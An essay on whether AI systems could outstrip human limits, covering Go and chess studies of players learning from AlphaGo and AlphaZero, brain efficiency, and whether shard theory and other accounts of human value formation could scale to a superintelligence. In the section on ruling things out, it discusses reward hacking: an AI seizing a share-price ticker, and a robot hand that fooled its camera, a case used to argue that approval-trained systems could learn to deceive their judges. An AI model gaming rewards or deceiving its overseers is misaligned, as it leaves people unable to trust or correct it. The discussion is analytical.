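Some limits are hard to attribute to either the learning mechanism or the body that carries it out. People forget, for example, perhaps because a brain has limited room or because new learning damages old memories. More neurons would add room but might do little to prevent the damage. Neural networks can also lose old skills when developers train them on new tasks, so part of human forgetting may come from something both kinds of learner share.

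A thought experiment helps with the sorting. Keep a chess player's way of learning exactly as it is, and change everything around it.

If the player could study for 300 years without ageing and kept improving, that would show that her lifespan had held her back. If she could then also think a thousand times faster, this would help less than one might expect, because she would spend nearly all her time waiting for her opponents to move. With that bodily limit removed, her surroundings would limit her, and she would need opponents as fast as she is. We could then give her a larger brain so that she could remember more positions. Finally, we could make a thousand copies of her, have each study a different opening, and let them pool everything they find.

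Suppose she still makes the same kind of mistake after all this, perhaps because her brain strengthens only habits that bring an advantage within ten moves. She would then never learn to value a sacrifice that brings one forty moves later, however many games she played. That would be a limit of the learning process, so a machine with the same learning rule would share it.

Nobody can do this to a person, and ordinary records of human progress are a poor substitute. Imagine that a player makes 40 mistakes per hundred moves after 100 hours of practice, 20 after 1,000 hours and 10 after 10,000 hours. Here are two formulas for her mistakes $E$ after $n$ hours:

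$$E_1(n) = 10\left(\frac{n}{10^4}\right)^{-0.301} \qquad\qquad E_2(n) = 1 + 9\left(\frac{n}{10^4}\right)^{-0.325}$$

With $E_1$, every tenfold increase in practice halves her mistakes, so they keep falling towards zero, whereas with $E_2$ they never fall below 1 per hundred moves, which is a true ceiling on how well she can play. But the formulas are almost identical over a human career. Both give 10 mistakes at 10,000 hours and 20 at 1,000 hours, and at 100 hours they give 40 and 41. A thousand copies with 10,000 hours each would have 10 million hours in total. If they could pool it all perfectly, they would make 1.3 mistakes according to $E_1$ and 2.0 according to $E_2$. With a million copies, the figures are 0.16 and 1.1.

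We therefore can't tell from a record of human improvement whether there is a ceiling far above human level. Under both formulas, progress is also very slow by the end of a career, since the next halving takes 90,000 more hours. A player might reasonably call that a plateau even if her learning process had no ceiling.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been through one part of this experiment, because their surroundings changed suddenly while their brains and lifespans stayed the same. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game about surrounding territory. Free programs of similar design, such as Leela Zero, followed in 2017. Before these programs, players learned new strategies only from other people. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how they went over the tournament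 moves of top players and discussed them with each other.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured what happened next. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo, a program stronger than any person, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the one the human played. Their quality score is

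$$100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move}),$$

with both rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97.

The quality of play was comparatively flat from 1950 to 2016 and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their records. Before the AI programs, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the novel ones by about 1.11, so the gap nearly closed. Players also left familiar sequences earlier than before.

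Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but three checks make it very unlikely that it explains all of it. When the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Play had also improved in moves 21 to 50, where memorised answers would be of little use because, by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Finally, play had improved in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

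A more worrying problem is that KataGo does the scoring. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that since 2017 human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, much more often. So players may score higher partly because they now play more like KataGo. Still, KataGo is far stronger than they are, so agreeing with it more often should usually mean playing better.

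There is also some evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a comparison between Go players who had access to the new programs and players in the Korean army, who couldn't use them. The players with access improved significantly, and the army players didn't. Army life might interfere with practice in other ways, but the result fits the timing in the main data.

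By 2015, professional Go players had performed at nearly the same level for 66 years. A better teacher was then enough to raise that level, so part of the limit came from the players' surroundings. It would have been a mistake to conclude in 2015 that human brains had reached their limit.

Another study that *Computers and chess masters* reviews found that the improvement in move quality levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. People still play far worse than the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives no human player an Elo rating above 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Elo ratings are used to predict how often one player beats another, so if these two ratings are on the same scale, a gap of 1,285 points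 means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Small errors are enough to produce such a gap because each player makes about a hundred moves in a game.

The toy model of several constraints predicts roughly this, though the Go data don't show which constraint now limits the players. It may be how many variations a person can work through in the time allowed, which is a limit of the body, or it may be something about how people learn from examples.

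Go programs that taught themselves mostly settled on openings that people already used, so they didn't show that everything people knew about Go was wrong. Beheim examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between people since 1600. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the yearly changes soon returned to their earlier size, and no major new family of openings appeared. This is compatible with the rise in the quality of play, because Beheim measured which openings people chose, not how well they played afterward.

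### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If machines are better partly because they know things people don't, we can ask whether a human brain can learn those things. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

Inside AlphaZero, each chess position produces a long list of numbers. To find concepts to teach, the researchers looked for simple directions in these numbers that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it had considered and rejected. They treated each such direction as a concept. They then kept only the concepts that another AI system could learn from examples, and that AlphaZero's games could account for better than human games could.

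Four grandmasters took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists three with ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
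|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king's position so much that White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

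Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have strong habits of judging positions by factors such as material and king safety, and that AlphaZero gives these less weight. In the second round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

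The study by Schut and colleagues had only four participants and no comparison group, and they describe it as a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach to another AI system, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But they do suggest that the best players could learn some of what they lacked. Perhaps no human had found it because nobody had shown them the right examples.

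### Whether surroundings or physics would stop any learner

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the limits set by surroundings are much more fundamental than the ones discussed so far, which developers seem able to change. He doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. On his view, intelligence is always suited to some body and environment, and most of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge that civilisation has stored outside their heads. Somebody born 10,000 years ago with Einstein's brain, for example, wouldn't have discovered relativity. Chollet concluded that a better brain alone wouldn't achieve very much, because its surroundings would hold it back.

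The Go results support part of this. Professionals played better once they had better teachers, though their brains hadn't changed. But the results show that surroundings can change quickly, and a machine's surroundings needn't resemble ours. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times and find out immediately who had won each game, which no human player has been able to do. Surroundings also don't explain every difference. A grandmaster and a beginner can look at the same chess position, and the grandmaster will see much more in it.

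Chollet's argument is stronger where feedback from the world is slow. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial. A very capable system might choose better trials or run more at once, but it would still have to wait for the results. That is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in chess, though we can't infer from it what level a system could eventually reach.

Jacob Cannell made an argument about the body instead, in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022). Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information,

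$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Reliable computation costs considerably more than the minimum, and so does sending signals along wires. Cannell argued that once these costs are included, the brain is already close to the best that physics allows for a machine with its energy supply. If he is right, nobody should expect to build a computer of the ordinary kind that does vastly more than a brain on the same power.

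Cannell's estimates are open to dispute, but even if they are correct, they limit how much computation a machine can get from each watt, not how many watts it can use. His comparison assumes a budget of about ten watts, and a data centre that draws 10 megawatts uses a million times that. Even if its chips were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, it could do as much computation as a thousand brains. Aircraft similarly use energy less efficiently than birds and make up for it by carrying more fuel.

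The brain's ten-watt power limit is a limit of the body, like skull size and lifespan, because a person can't decide to run their brain on 10 megawatts. Efficiency still affects what AI costs to run, and so who can afford it and how many copies they can run. It also matters to anyone who expects a system to become far more capable without using more power.

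## The argument that value formation is too poorly understood to exclude scaling

Weighing birds wouldn't tell anyone how much an aircraft can lift, but a theory of lift would. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people come to care about each other. In the 2022 exchange beneath Turner's post, the reply to the worry about power turned this gap into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can exclude a version of human value formation that works in a superintelligence without knowing why the human process works and where it fails.
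2. Knowing that requires an account that predicts which experiences produce which values.
3. Nobody has such an account.
4. So nobody is entitled to exclude such a version.

The conclusion is about what people can justifiably claim today. It could be true even if every attempt to scale up human kindness would fail, as long as nobody can currently know that.

### Two ways to explain why people are nice

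The request in the reply had been for a mechanistic, step-by-step understanding that allows reliable predictions. Someone answered that they had never seen such an understanding of anything in human psychology, and asked for an example. The response contrasted two explanations of niceness.

One explanation is that people are nice because evolution selected them to be nice. The other describes a mechanism in which certain reward circuits strengthen certain habits of thought. This happens in most childhoods because most children have certain experiences, and it works because children have by then learned many concepts just from predicting what comes next. The commenter used letters in place of the actual circuits and experiences, and admitted they could fill in only some of the story.

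Polar bears show why the first kind of explanation isn't enough. They look white, presumably because pale bears were better at sneaking up on seals. That explanation would hold equally well if their hairs contained white pigment, but the hairs are colourless and scatter light. Someone who wanted to manufacture a similar coat would need to know this, and couldn't infer it from the advantage in hunting.

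The order of events matters because a reward can only strengthen a concept the baby already has. A baby that gets comfort from its mother before it has any concept of a person might become attached to warmth or milk, whereas one that already has the concept can become attached to her. A developer who knew only that evolution favoured attachment would have no reason to think about this order.

Another commenter argued that AI systems won't face the evolutionary pressures that produced empathy, so any plan that relies on empathy is hopelessly naive. Turner's side replied that, by the same reasoning, planes can't fly because nobody bred them for flight. This is a good reply because evolution built a learning process that usually produces empathy, and engineers might be able to copy that process without repeating the evolution behind it.

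The reason a trait evolved is a poor guide to when it operates. Even if kindness evolved because neighbours returned favours, people also adopt unrelated children and tip waiters in towns they will never visit again. An evolutionary explanation can still suggest where to look for weaknesses. In this case, kindness might depend on having neighbours who can return favours.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner offered their own account of the parts in September 2022 and called it shard theory. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes it as a research programme on how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it ends up with. One of Pope and Turner's examples is a baby who likes juice:

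1. The baby's genes build a cortex, the outer part of the brain, whose local connections start out more or less random. They also build fixed circuits deeper down that respond to simple things such as sugar.
2. The cortex learns to predict what the baby will see, hear and feel. Along the way it forms concepts, including one for juice pouches.
3. The baby happens to drink some juice. The sugar triggers a reward circuit, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, so they become more likely in similar situations. The baby now tends to grab any pouch within reach.
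4. When a pouch is out of reach, moving towards it leads to reward, so the brain strengthens that too. When the pouch is out of sight, the same happens with thinking about where it might be.
5. The baby ends up with a set of learned influences that push it towards juice whenever something brings juice to mind. Pope and Turner call this a shard. People have many shards, and their plans are a compromise between the ones that are active at the time.

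Caring about a friend could develop in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, describes a person for whom seeing a friend smile triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship shard.

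Pope and Turner think something like this has to happen because genes can't refer directly to most of what people value. For instance, the concept of death forms in a slightly different place in each brain, so genes can't connect it to fear in advance. Genes also can't contain a circuit for a person's own sister, so simple rewards must somehow lead to love for particular people.

If shard theory is right, developers might be able to produce kindness by giving the right rewards in the right order, but the theory doesn't yet specify the rewards or the order. Its supporters predict that people with the same kind of brain will come to value different things if their experiences differ, and that people who can't walk will have similar values whether the cause is in the brain or the legs, as long as their other abilities and rewards are the same. The first prediction follows from almost any theory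 of learning, and neither identifies the childhood experiences that make someone kind. One sympathetic commenter asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons can move from one shard to another, and thought the theory needed mathematics before it could give specific predictions. A harsher commenter thought most of the theory's true claims were already in the scientific literature under other names.

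### What twin studies add

In October 2022 an evolutionary psychologist objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. He cited evidence from behaviour genetics, which compares relatives to estimate a trait's heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences.

The simplest method uses twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar homes, and the effects of genes simply add up, then

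$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

where $r$ is the correlation between twins, $A$ is the heritability, and $C$ is the share of variation due to whatever children in one home have in common. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a questionnaire about fairness, and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then $A$ is 0.40 and $C$ is 0.05. The remaining 0.55 comes from experiences the twins didn't share, chance, and errors in the questionnaire.

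These figures are invented but fairly typical. The critic cited a 2015 analysis that pooled 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits. Growing up in the same home usually made little difference. Political values are about 40% heritable, and researchers have also found some heritability in people's concern for justice and willingness to help. Genetic differences also affect the wiring of the cortex, which counts against the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random.

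Defenders of shard theory replied that a trait can be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution can't have built a circuit for algebra. Genes might influence values indirectly, by affecting how fast part of the brain learns or how strongly someone reacts to a frown. The critic had also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, heritability should fall as children get older, whereas it often rises. The defenders could answer that the rewards themselves change with age, most obviously at puberty. Older children also choose more of their own surroundings, which lets the effects of small genetic differences grow.

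So twin studies don't refute shard theory, though they suggest that its picture of "crude" rewards and a random cortex leaves out a lot. They also make it harder to find the experiences that make people kind. If parents' choices made a big difference, children from the same home should resemble each other more than their genes alone would explain, and mostly they don't. Perhaps nearly every home provides the experiences that matter, or perhaps those experiences happen to one child and not the other.

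Twin studies can only measure the effects of differences that exist among the families studied, so they don't show that upbringing is unimportant. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, suggests that a society-wide change in what counts as normal child-rearing may be altering the moral sense. If every family changed in the same way, twin studies within that society would not detect the effect. An AI system's training differs from a normal childhood far more than one home differs from another, so the twin results don't apply to it.

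### Goals that change other goals

A different criticism comes from psychology and neuroscience. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, found that shard theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, the kind of learning by which a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell. But the theory doesn't address top-down influences, in which a broader goal or belief affects what someone learns to value. A follow-up comment on the post accepted the theory for very simple reward learners and raised the possibility that larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals.

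Someone who is disgusted by the idea of eating ant larvae might decide that their disgust is silly and that they want to be more adventurous. One commenter on a related post described several things that could happen next. The person's description of themselves might change while the disgust stays the same. Or two parts of the brain might both be connected to the reward system, and one might retrain the other. Nobody knows which usually happens.

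This matters for scaling because a much more capable learner could probably revise itself much more thoroughly. Another commenter said that if they could edit their own mind, they would keep goals such as having a positive impact and getting very good at some skill, and remove vengefulness and the desire for good food. That edit sounds mostly harmless. But to predict whether kindness would survive such editing, we would need to know how people decide which desires to keep, as well as how rewards build up kindness.

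### Byrnes on social drives

Steven Byrnes, now at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed recent attempt to fill in the missing circuits. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) is the latest version of his proposal, which he had already published as a blog post. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out without knowledge, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains reactions that the genes specify. He tries to explain how the Steering Subsystem can respond to what the Learning Subsystem has learned. For example, you feel pleased if Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, even though your genes contain no information about Jun, Xiu or the English language.

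Byrnes's proposed solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* has four parts. First, the brainstem reacts to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and these reactions switch on a signal that means roughly "I'm thinking of a person". Second, other circuits learn which thoughts tend to come with that signal, so eventually just thinking about a friend switches it on.

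Third, the Steering Subsystem controls what those circuits learn by controlling attention. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brainstem forces your attention onto the spider before the learning happens, so you learn to fear the spider and not Taylor Swift.

The fourth part is the most speculative. When the signal for another person switches on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body's feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be a guess about how the other person feels, and the Steering Subsystem can treat it as one. It can reward you when a friend seems happy, or when an enemy seems miserable.

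Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about you. If they seem pleased, the circuit rewards you for pleasing them. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides its effects into four kinds of reward (sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation), depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether their feelings are about you.

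This is much closer to the kind of explanation the 2022 commenter wanted. Byrnes says a full answer would look like readable pseudocode (an outline of a program) that fits people's behaviour, evolution and neurons. He says someone could look for the signal by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which cells it sends messages to, and studying those cells one by one. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he argues that rodent studies have clearly shown that groups of neurons in the Steering Subsystem can control innate social reactions and drives. So the general idea has experimental support, but nobody has found the particular human circuit he describes.

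Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems rock-solid, but he is less confident in his later claims and considers his examples of particular social instincts oversimplified at best. Readers have found cases that don't fit easily. One, in the discussion of *Social drives 1*, cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of people said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, while 31% said they wouldn't. Byrnes's circuit seems to predict that most people would enjoy such an enemy's suffering. The respondents might not act as they said, or might save the fighter out of duty, but the circuit alone doesn't explain their answers. The same reader pointed out that gratitude feels more like owing a debt than like enjoying approval.

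The discussion of *Social drives 2*, the companion post on approval, has a similar gap. Wanting approval can explain why people keep enforcing an existing norm, but something else must have started it. People punish even harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Someone replied that social patterns might first arise for non-social reasons and then become part of what people approve of. That may be right, but nobody in the comment thread tested it.

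Researchers who agree about rewards still disagree about whether kindness needs a special reward. One view is that children may learn to be nice simply because other people respond well to it. A critic objected that a habit learned for praise might not survive a move from a small town to a big city. The reply was that quoting the Bible might stop earning praise in the city, but being nice would still earn it. The two views on whether kindness needs a special reward could lead to opposite forecasts for an AI system that didn't need anyone's praise, and the evidence so far doesn't settle which is right.

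People can already make some rough predictions about value formation. One commenter suggested that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who somehow understood the innate reward system could have predicted that people everywhere would care about their own group, love their children and want revenge. That seems plausible, but it is less clear that the anthropologist would have predicted that some people would refuse to eat meat for the animals' sake, or that governments would recognise human rights for strangers. These rough predictions are weakest about concern for those with little power, which is what people most want to know about in a superintelligence. The third premise is therefore true, though neuroscientists know much more than it might suggest.

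### Ruling things out without a full account

The first premise is much too strong as it stands. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines. Physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the academy had to rely on the mechanics of its day and on a long record of failed attempts using falling weights, water wheels and magnets. Today a physicist can reject a new design without looking at its gears, because the conservation of energy applies however they fit together.

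We can rule something out without knowing every detail if it would violate a general law, or if it has failed many times under conditions varied enough that a hidden exception seems unlikely.

A commenter on Turner's post proposed something like a general law, using the example of an AI system that runs a company and gets a reward whenever the share price on a ticker rises. While the system is weak, it can raise the price only by running the company well. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. If every reward learner did this, no reward-based version of human value formation would still work in a very powerful learner, and we could know that without studying how children form values.

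But a trained system needn't have its training score as a goal, as Pope told Filan about GPT-4. Another commenter said most people wouldn't press a button for endless pleasure if it killed someone they loved. On the other side, the commenter who gave the share-price example mentioned contraception, which lets people enjoy sex without having children. People seem to protect some of the things their rewards led them to and bypass others. Conservation of energy has no such exceptions, so the ticker argument identifies a danger but doesn't exclude every version.

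The many rulers who treated their subjects terribly are not enough evidence to rule out scaling. Each could be counted as a failed test of whether kindness survives power, but the tests are too similar. Every emperor had a human brain, spent years as a helpless child, and relied on guards and cooks who could kill him. Some powerful people also behaved well. Nobody has tried any version of human value formation in a learner far more capable than people, so it has not been tested under the conditions that matter.

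More limited exclusions are easier to defend. In one well-known failure, a robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object instead moved in front of the camera so that it appeared to have succeeded. A critic of shard theory used this case to argue that if approval builds values, it will also build habits of deceiving people whenever that earns approval. The critic suspected that such habits do less harm among humans because they can't reliably fool each other. If that's right, a system far cleverer than its judges would lack this protection.

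This is a good reason to doubt one version of the process, even without a complete theory of human values. It doesn't apply directly to a version like Byrnes's, in which the reward comes from the learner's own guess about how someone feels. That version might fail for other reasons, but someone would have to show what they are.

We can exclude a single version by finding one part that it depends on and that would fail. To exclude all of them, we have to do this for each version or find such a part that every version needs. We should therefore weaken the first premise to the claim that excluding every version takes a good account of the process, a general law, or failures across a wide range of relevant conditions. Nobody has any of these yet, so the conclusion still follows. But particular proposals are now open to criticism, which agrees with the concession in the original exchange that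 some subprocesses are easier to rule out than others.

### The same ignorance on the other side

If nobody understands value formation well enough to say that it won't scale, nobody can say that it will either, because both claims are about a learner unlike any that people have observed.

The history of scurvy shows how a remedy can fail when people don't understand why it works. By the end of the eighteenth century the British navy knew that lemon juice prevented the disease, though nobody had heard of vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy, which didn't know which property of lemons mattered, switched to West Indian limes, which seemed just as good because they were also sour. The lime juice it issued contained very little of the vitamin. Few people noticed until scurvy broke out on polar expeditions, because steamships had made most voyages too short for the disease to develop.

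Someone who copies human value formation into a machine could make the same mistake. Pope compares this to copying a painting, where rerunning a half-understood process preserves things nobody thought to list. The comparison works best when the copy closely resembles the original. A superintelligence would differ from a child in its abilities, body and dependence on others, and the process might need any of these to be like a child's.

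However, ignorance doesn't affect the two sides in exactly the same way. The claim that every version fails is like a ceiling, since a single working version would refute it. There may be very many versions to try, so a blanket exclusion deserves particular suspicion. But developers have to choose one version, and their choice can be safe only if every part of it works under the new conditions, which is much harder to establish when value formation is poorly understood.

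Shard theory's supporters seem to recognise this. In the discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one of Pope's collaborators said the plan was to understand what human values are and how they form, and to use that to recreate the important part in an AI system, rather than to imitate evolution and hope that human values came out. That plan needs an account of value formation, which is missing according to the third premise. The ignorance argument can justify searching for such an account, but the plan can't go ahead until someone finds one.

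### Not excluded, plausible and likely

A claim is *not excluded* if nobody has a good argument that it's false. It is *plausible* if there is also some reason to believe it and no known fact makes it very hard to believe. It is *likely* if it is more probable than not. People often treat a claim that meets one of these standards as if it met the next, especially when they have just argued successfully that it is not excluded.

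The ignorance argument shows only that scaling is not excluded. Making it plausible requires other evidence, and some exists. People show that a learning process can produce real concern for others, including weaker beings. Byrnes's work suggests that part of this concern might come from circuits simple enough to describe. On that basis, I think some version of this process could plausibly work in a system moderately more capable than people, but I am much less sure about a superintelligence.

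"Likely" is a long way off. Suppose, with made-up figures, that researchers have a 50% chance of identifying the mechanism in time. If they do, they have a 60% chance of reproducing it in a machine, and if that works, there is a 50% chance that it keeps working in a superintelligence. If all that goes well, there is a 70% chance that developers actually use it. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

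$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.105,$$

or about one in ten, although no single step is worse than even. Someone could reasonably choose much higher or lower figures. None of them would come from the ignorance argument.

A one-in-ten chance can be worth some researchers' time when the problem is this serious. Countless ideas that haven't been ruled out still aren't worth pursuing, but this one has the advantage, which Turner emphasised, that people do come to care about things, so there is certainly a mechanism to find. The research could also be useful if the answer is disappointing. If it turned out that children become honest only because adults can catch them lying, developers would have a specific reason not to rely on approval when training a system that nobody can catch.

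Turner went further and thought that studying people should be a top priority for many researchers. Supporting that claim would require comparing the study of people with other alignment work, including how soon each might produce something developers can use. Tracing circuits in the hypothalamus could take decades, whereas researchers can vary the rewards given to a small neural network this month and see what it learns to pursue. Such experiments can't show what a superintelligence would value, but they can test whether the order of rewards matters in the way shard theorists expect, and they take few enough resources to be worth running even if the idea is unlikely to be right.

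## What differences between people show about room for improvement

The commenter who argued that nobody understands value formation well enough to exclude scaling also gave a positive reason to think scaling might work. People differ enormously in how much they care about others. Some give a kidney to a stranger, and some won't give up a seat on a bus. It's natural to read this as bad news, since it shows how often the process fails. The commenter read it as good news:

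1. People vary widely in how much they care about others, including those weaker than themselves.
2. Someone who picks the kindest of $n$ people has applied only $\log_2 n$ bits of selection.
3. The kindest person in 1,000 is therefore only about ten bits away from a typical one.
4. If the process that makes people kind had no room left, people would differ very little.
5. So the process has room to go further.

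### Counting bits of selection

One bit of selection cuts a group in half. Keeping the kinder half of 1,024 people, then the kinder half of those, and so on, leaves one person after ten rounds, so selecting the kindest of 1,024 people takes $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. Selecting the kindest of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1{,}000$, or just under 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses the same measure for any process that hits a small target. The measure is the base-two logarithm of one over the probability that a random draw does at least as well.

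The number of bits depends on what you draw from. Yudkowsky notes that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. But if you drew from plays by professional playwrights, a very good one might be only ten bits away. Similarly, a kind person is ten bits from a typical person, but a typical person already has a human brain and childhood, which an untrained network lacks. The commenter's plan was to understand the human process first and then push it further, so the ten bits measure only the second step.

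Bits also measure how rare a person's level of kindness is rather than how kind they are. In a group of 1,000 nearly identical people, the kindest would still be ten bits from typical, though hardly any kinder than the rest. To know how large a difference in kindness ten bits represents, you have to know how the trait is distributed.

### What ten bits gets you

Suppose kindness follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height fairly well. The standard deviation (SD) measures its spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above average the best of $n$ people will be, in SDs:

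$$E_{\max}(n) \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

It works for groups of up to 100 million. For larger groups, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an approximation of the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws. The expected best is half that distance.

| Number of people | Bits of selection | Expected best, in SDs above average |
|---|---|---|
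| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 4.87 |
| 8 billion | 32.9 | 6.4 |

If men's heights have an SD of 7 centimetres, the tallest of 1,000 men should be about 23 centimetres above average, and the tallest of a million about 34. Going from 1,000 to a million doubles the bits of selection but increases the height above average by only about half. You would need around $10^{23}$ people to expect one who is ten SDs above average.

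All this assumes that we can see how kind people are. In practice we would have to use something like a questionnaire or a record of donations. Gwern, in *Common Selection Scenarios*, gives the correction, which is to multiply the expected gain by the correlation $r$ between the measure and the real trait. With $r = 0.5$, the best scorer among 1,000 people is on average

$$0.5 \times 3.24 = 1.62$$

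The best scorer would be, on average, about 1.6 SDs above the mean in real kindness, and about one person in twenty is kinder than that. For the best scorer to average 3.24 SDs in real kindness, you would have to test about 14 billion people, more than are alive.

This makes the kindest person in 1,000 hard to find, though no less kind, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study how very kind people got that way. The errors also might not be random. One commenter on *selection has a quality ceiling*, an essay about hiring, warned that choosing from a very large group tends to select liars who have learned to game the test. Someone searching for the kindest person in a million could easily end up with whoever is best at seeming kind.

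### A trait can vary widely and still have a limit

The fourth premise is the weak one. People's eyesight varies enormously, but there is a firm limit on how good it can get.

Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from letters that a person with standard vision can read from 200 feet. A few people have about 20/10 vision, so they see twice as much detail as the standard. That is a twentyfold range, even without counting people who are blind. But almost nobody sees much better than 20/10. The centre of the retina has roughly 120 light-sensitive cones for each degree of the visual field. To tell a dark stripe from the light one beside it, the eye needs at least one cone for each stripe, so it can distinguish at most about 60 pairs of stripes per degree, which is about twice the 30 that standard vision distinguishes.

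The fourth premise fails here because people can differ a lot even if there is a limit none of them can exceed. Some people see poorly because their eyes are too long or too short, or because their lenses have gone cloudy. We can't infer from this whether anyone could see better than the people who see best.

A toy model shows how little the spread tells us. Let $x$ be how strongly the causes of kindness act on someone, in SDs above average, and compare two ways in which kindness could depend on them:

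$$K_1 = 50 + 25x \qquad\qquad K_2 = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

| | $K_1$ (no limit) | $K_2$ (levels off at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50 | 50 |
| 1 SD above average | 75 | 73 |
| 3.24 SDs (expected best of 1,000) | 131 | 96 |
| 4.87 SDs (expected best of a million) | 172 | 99 |
| 10 SDs | 300 | just under 100 |

The two cases are almost the same among ordinary people, and even across the whole population the standard deviations of the scores are similar, at 25 points in the first case and about 21 in the second. But in the first case the process could produce something far kinder than anyone who has ever lived, while in the second the kindest person in 1,000 is already close to the limit.

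Skills also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a program can now play provably correct checkers. No player can improve on that, however many people or machines we choose from. Go seems to have much more room. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, guesses that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths. Yet human players vary widely at both games, and the best player in 1,000 is ten bits from typical at either.

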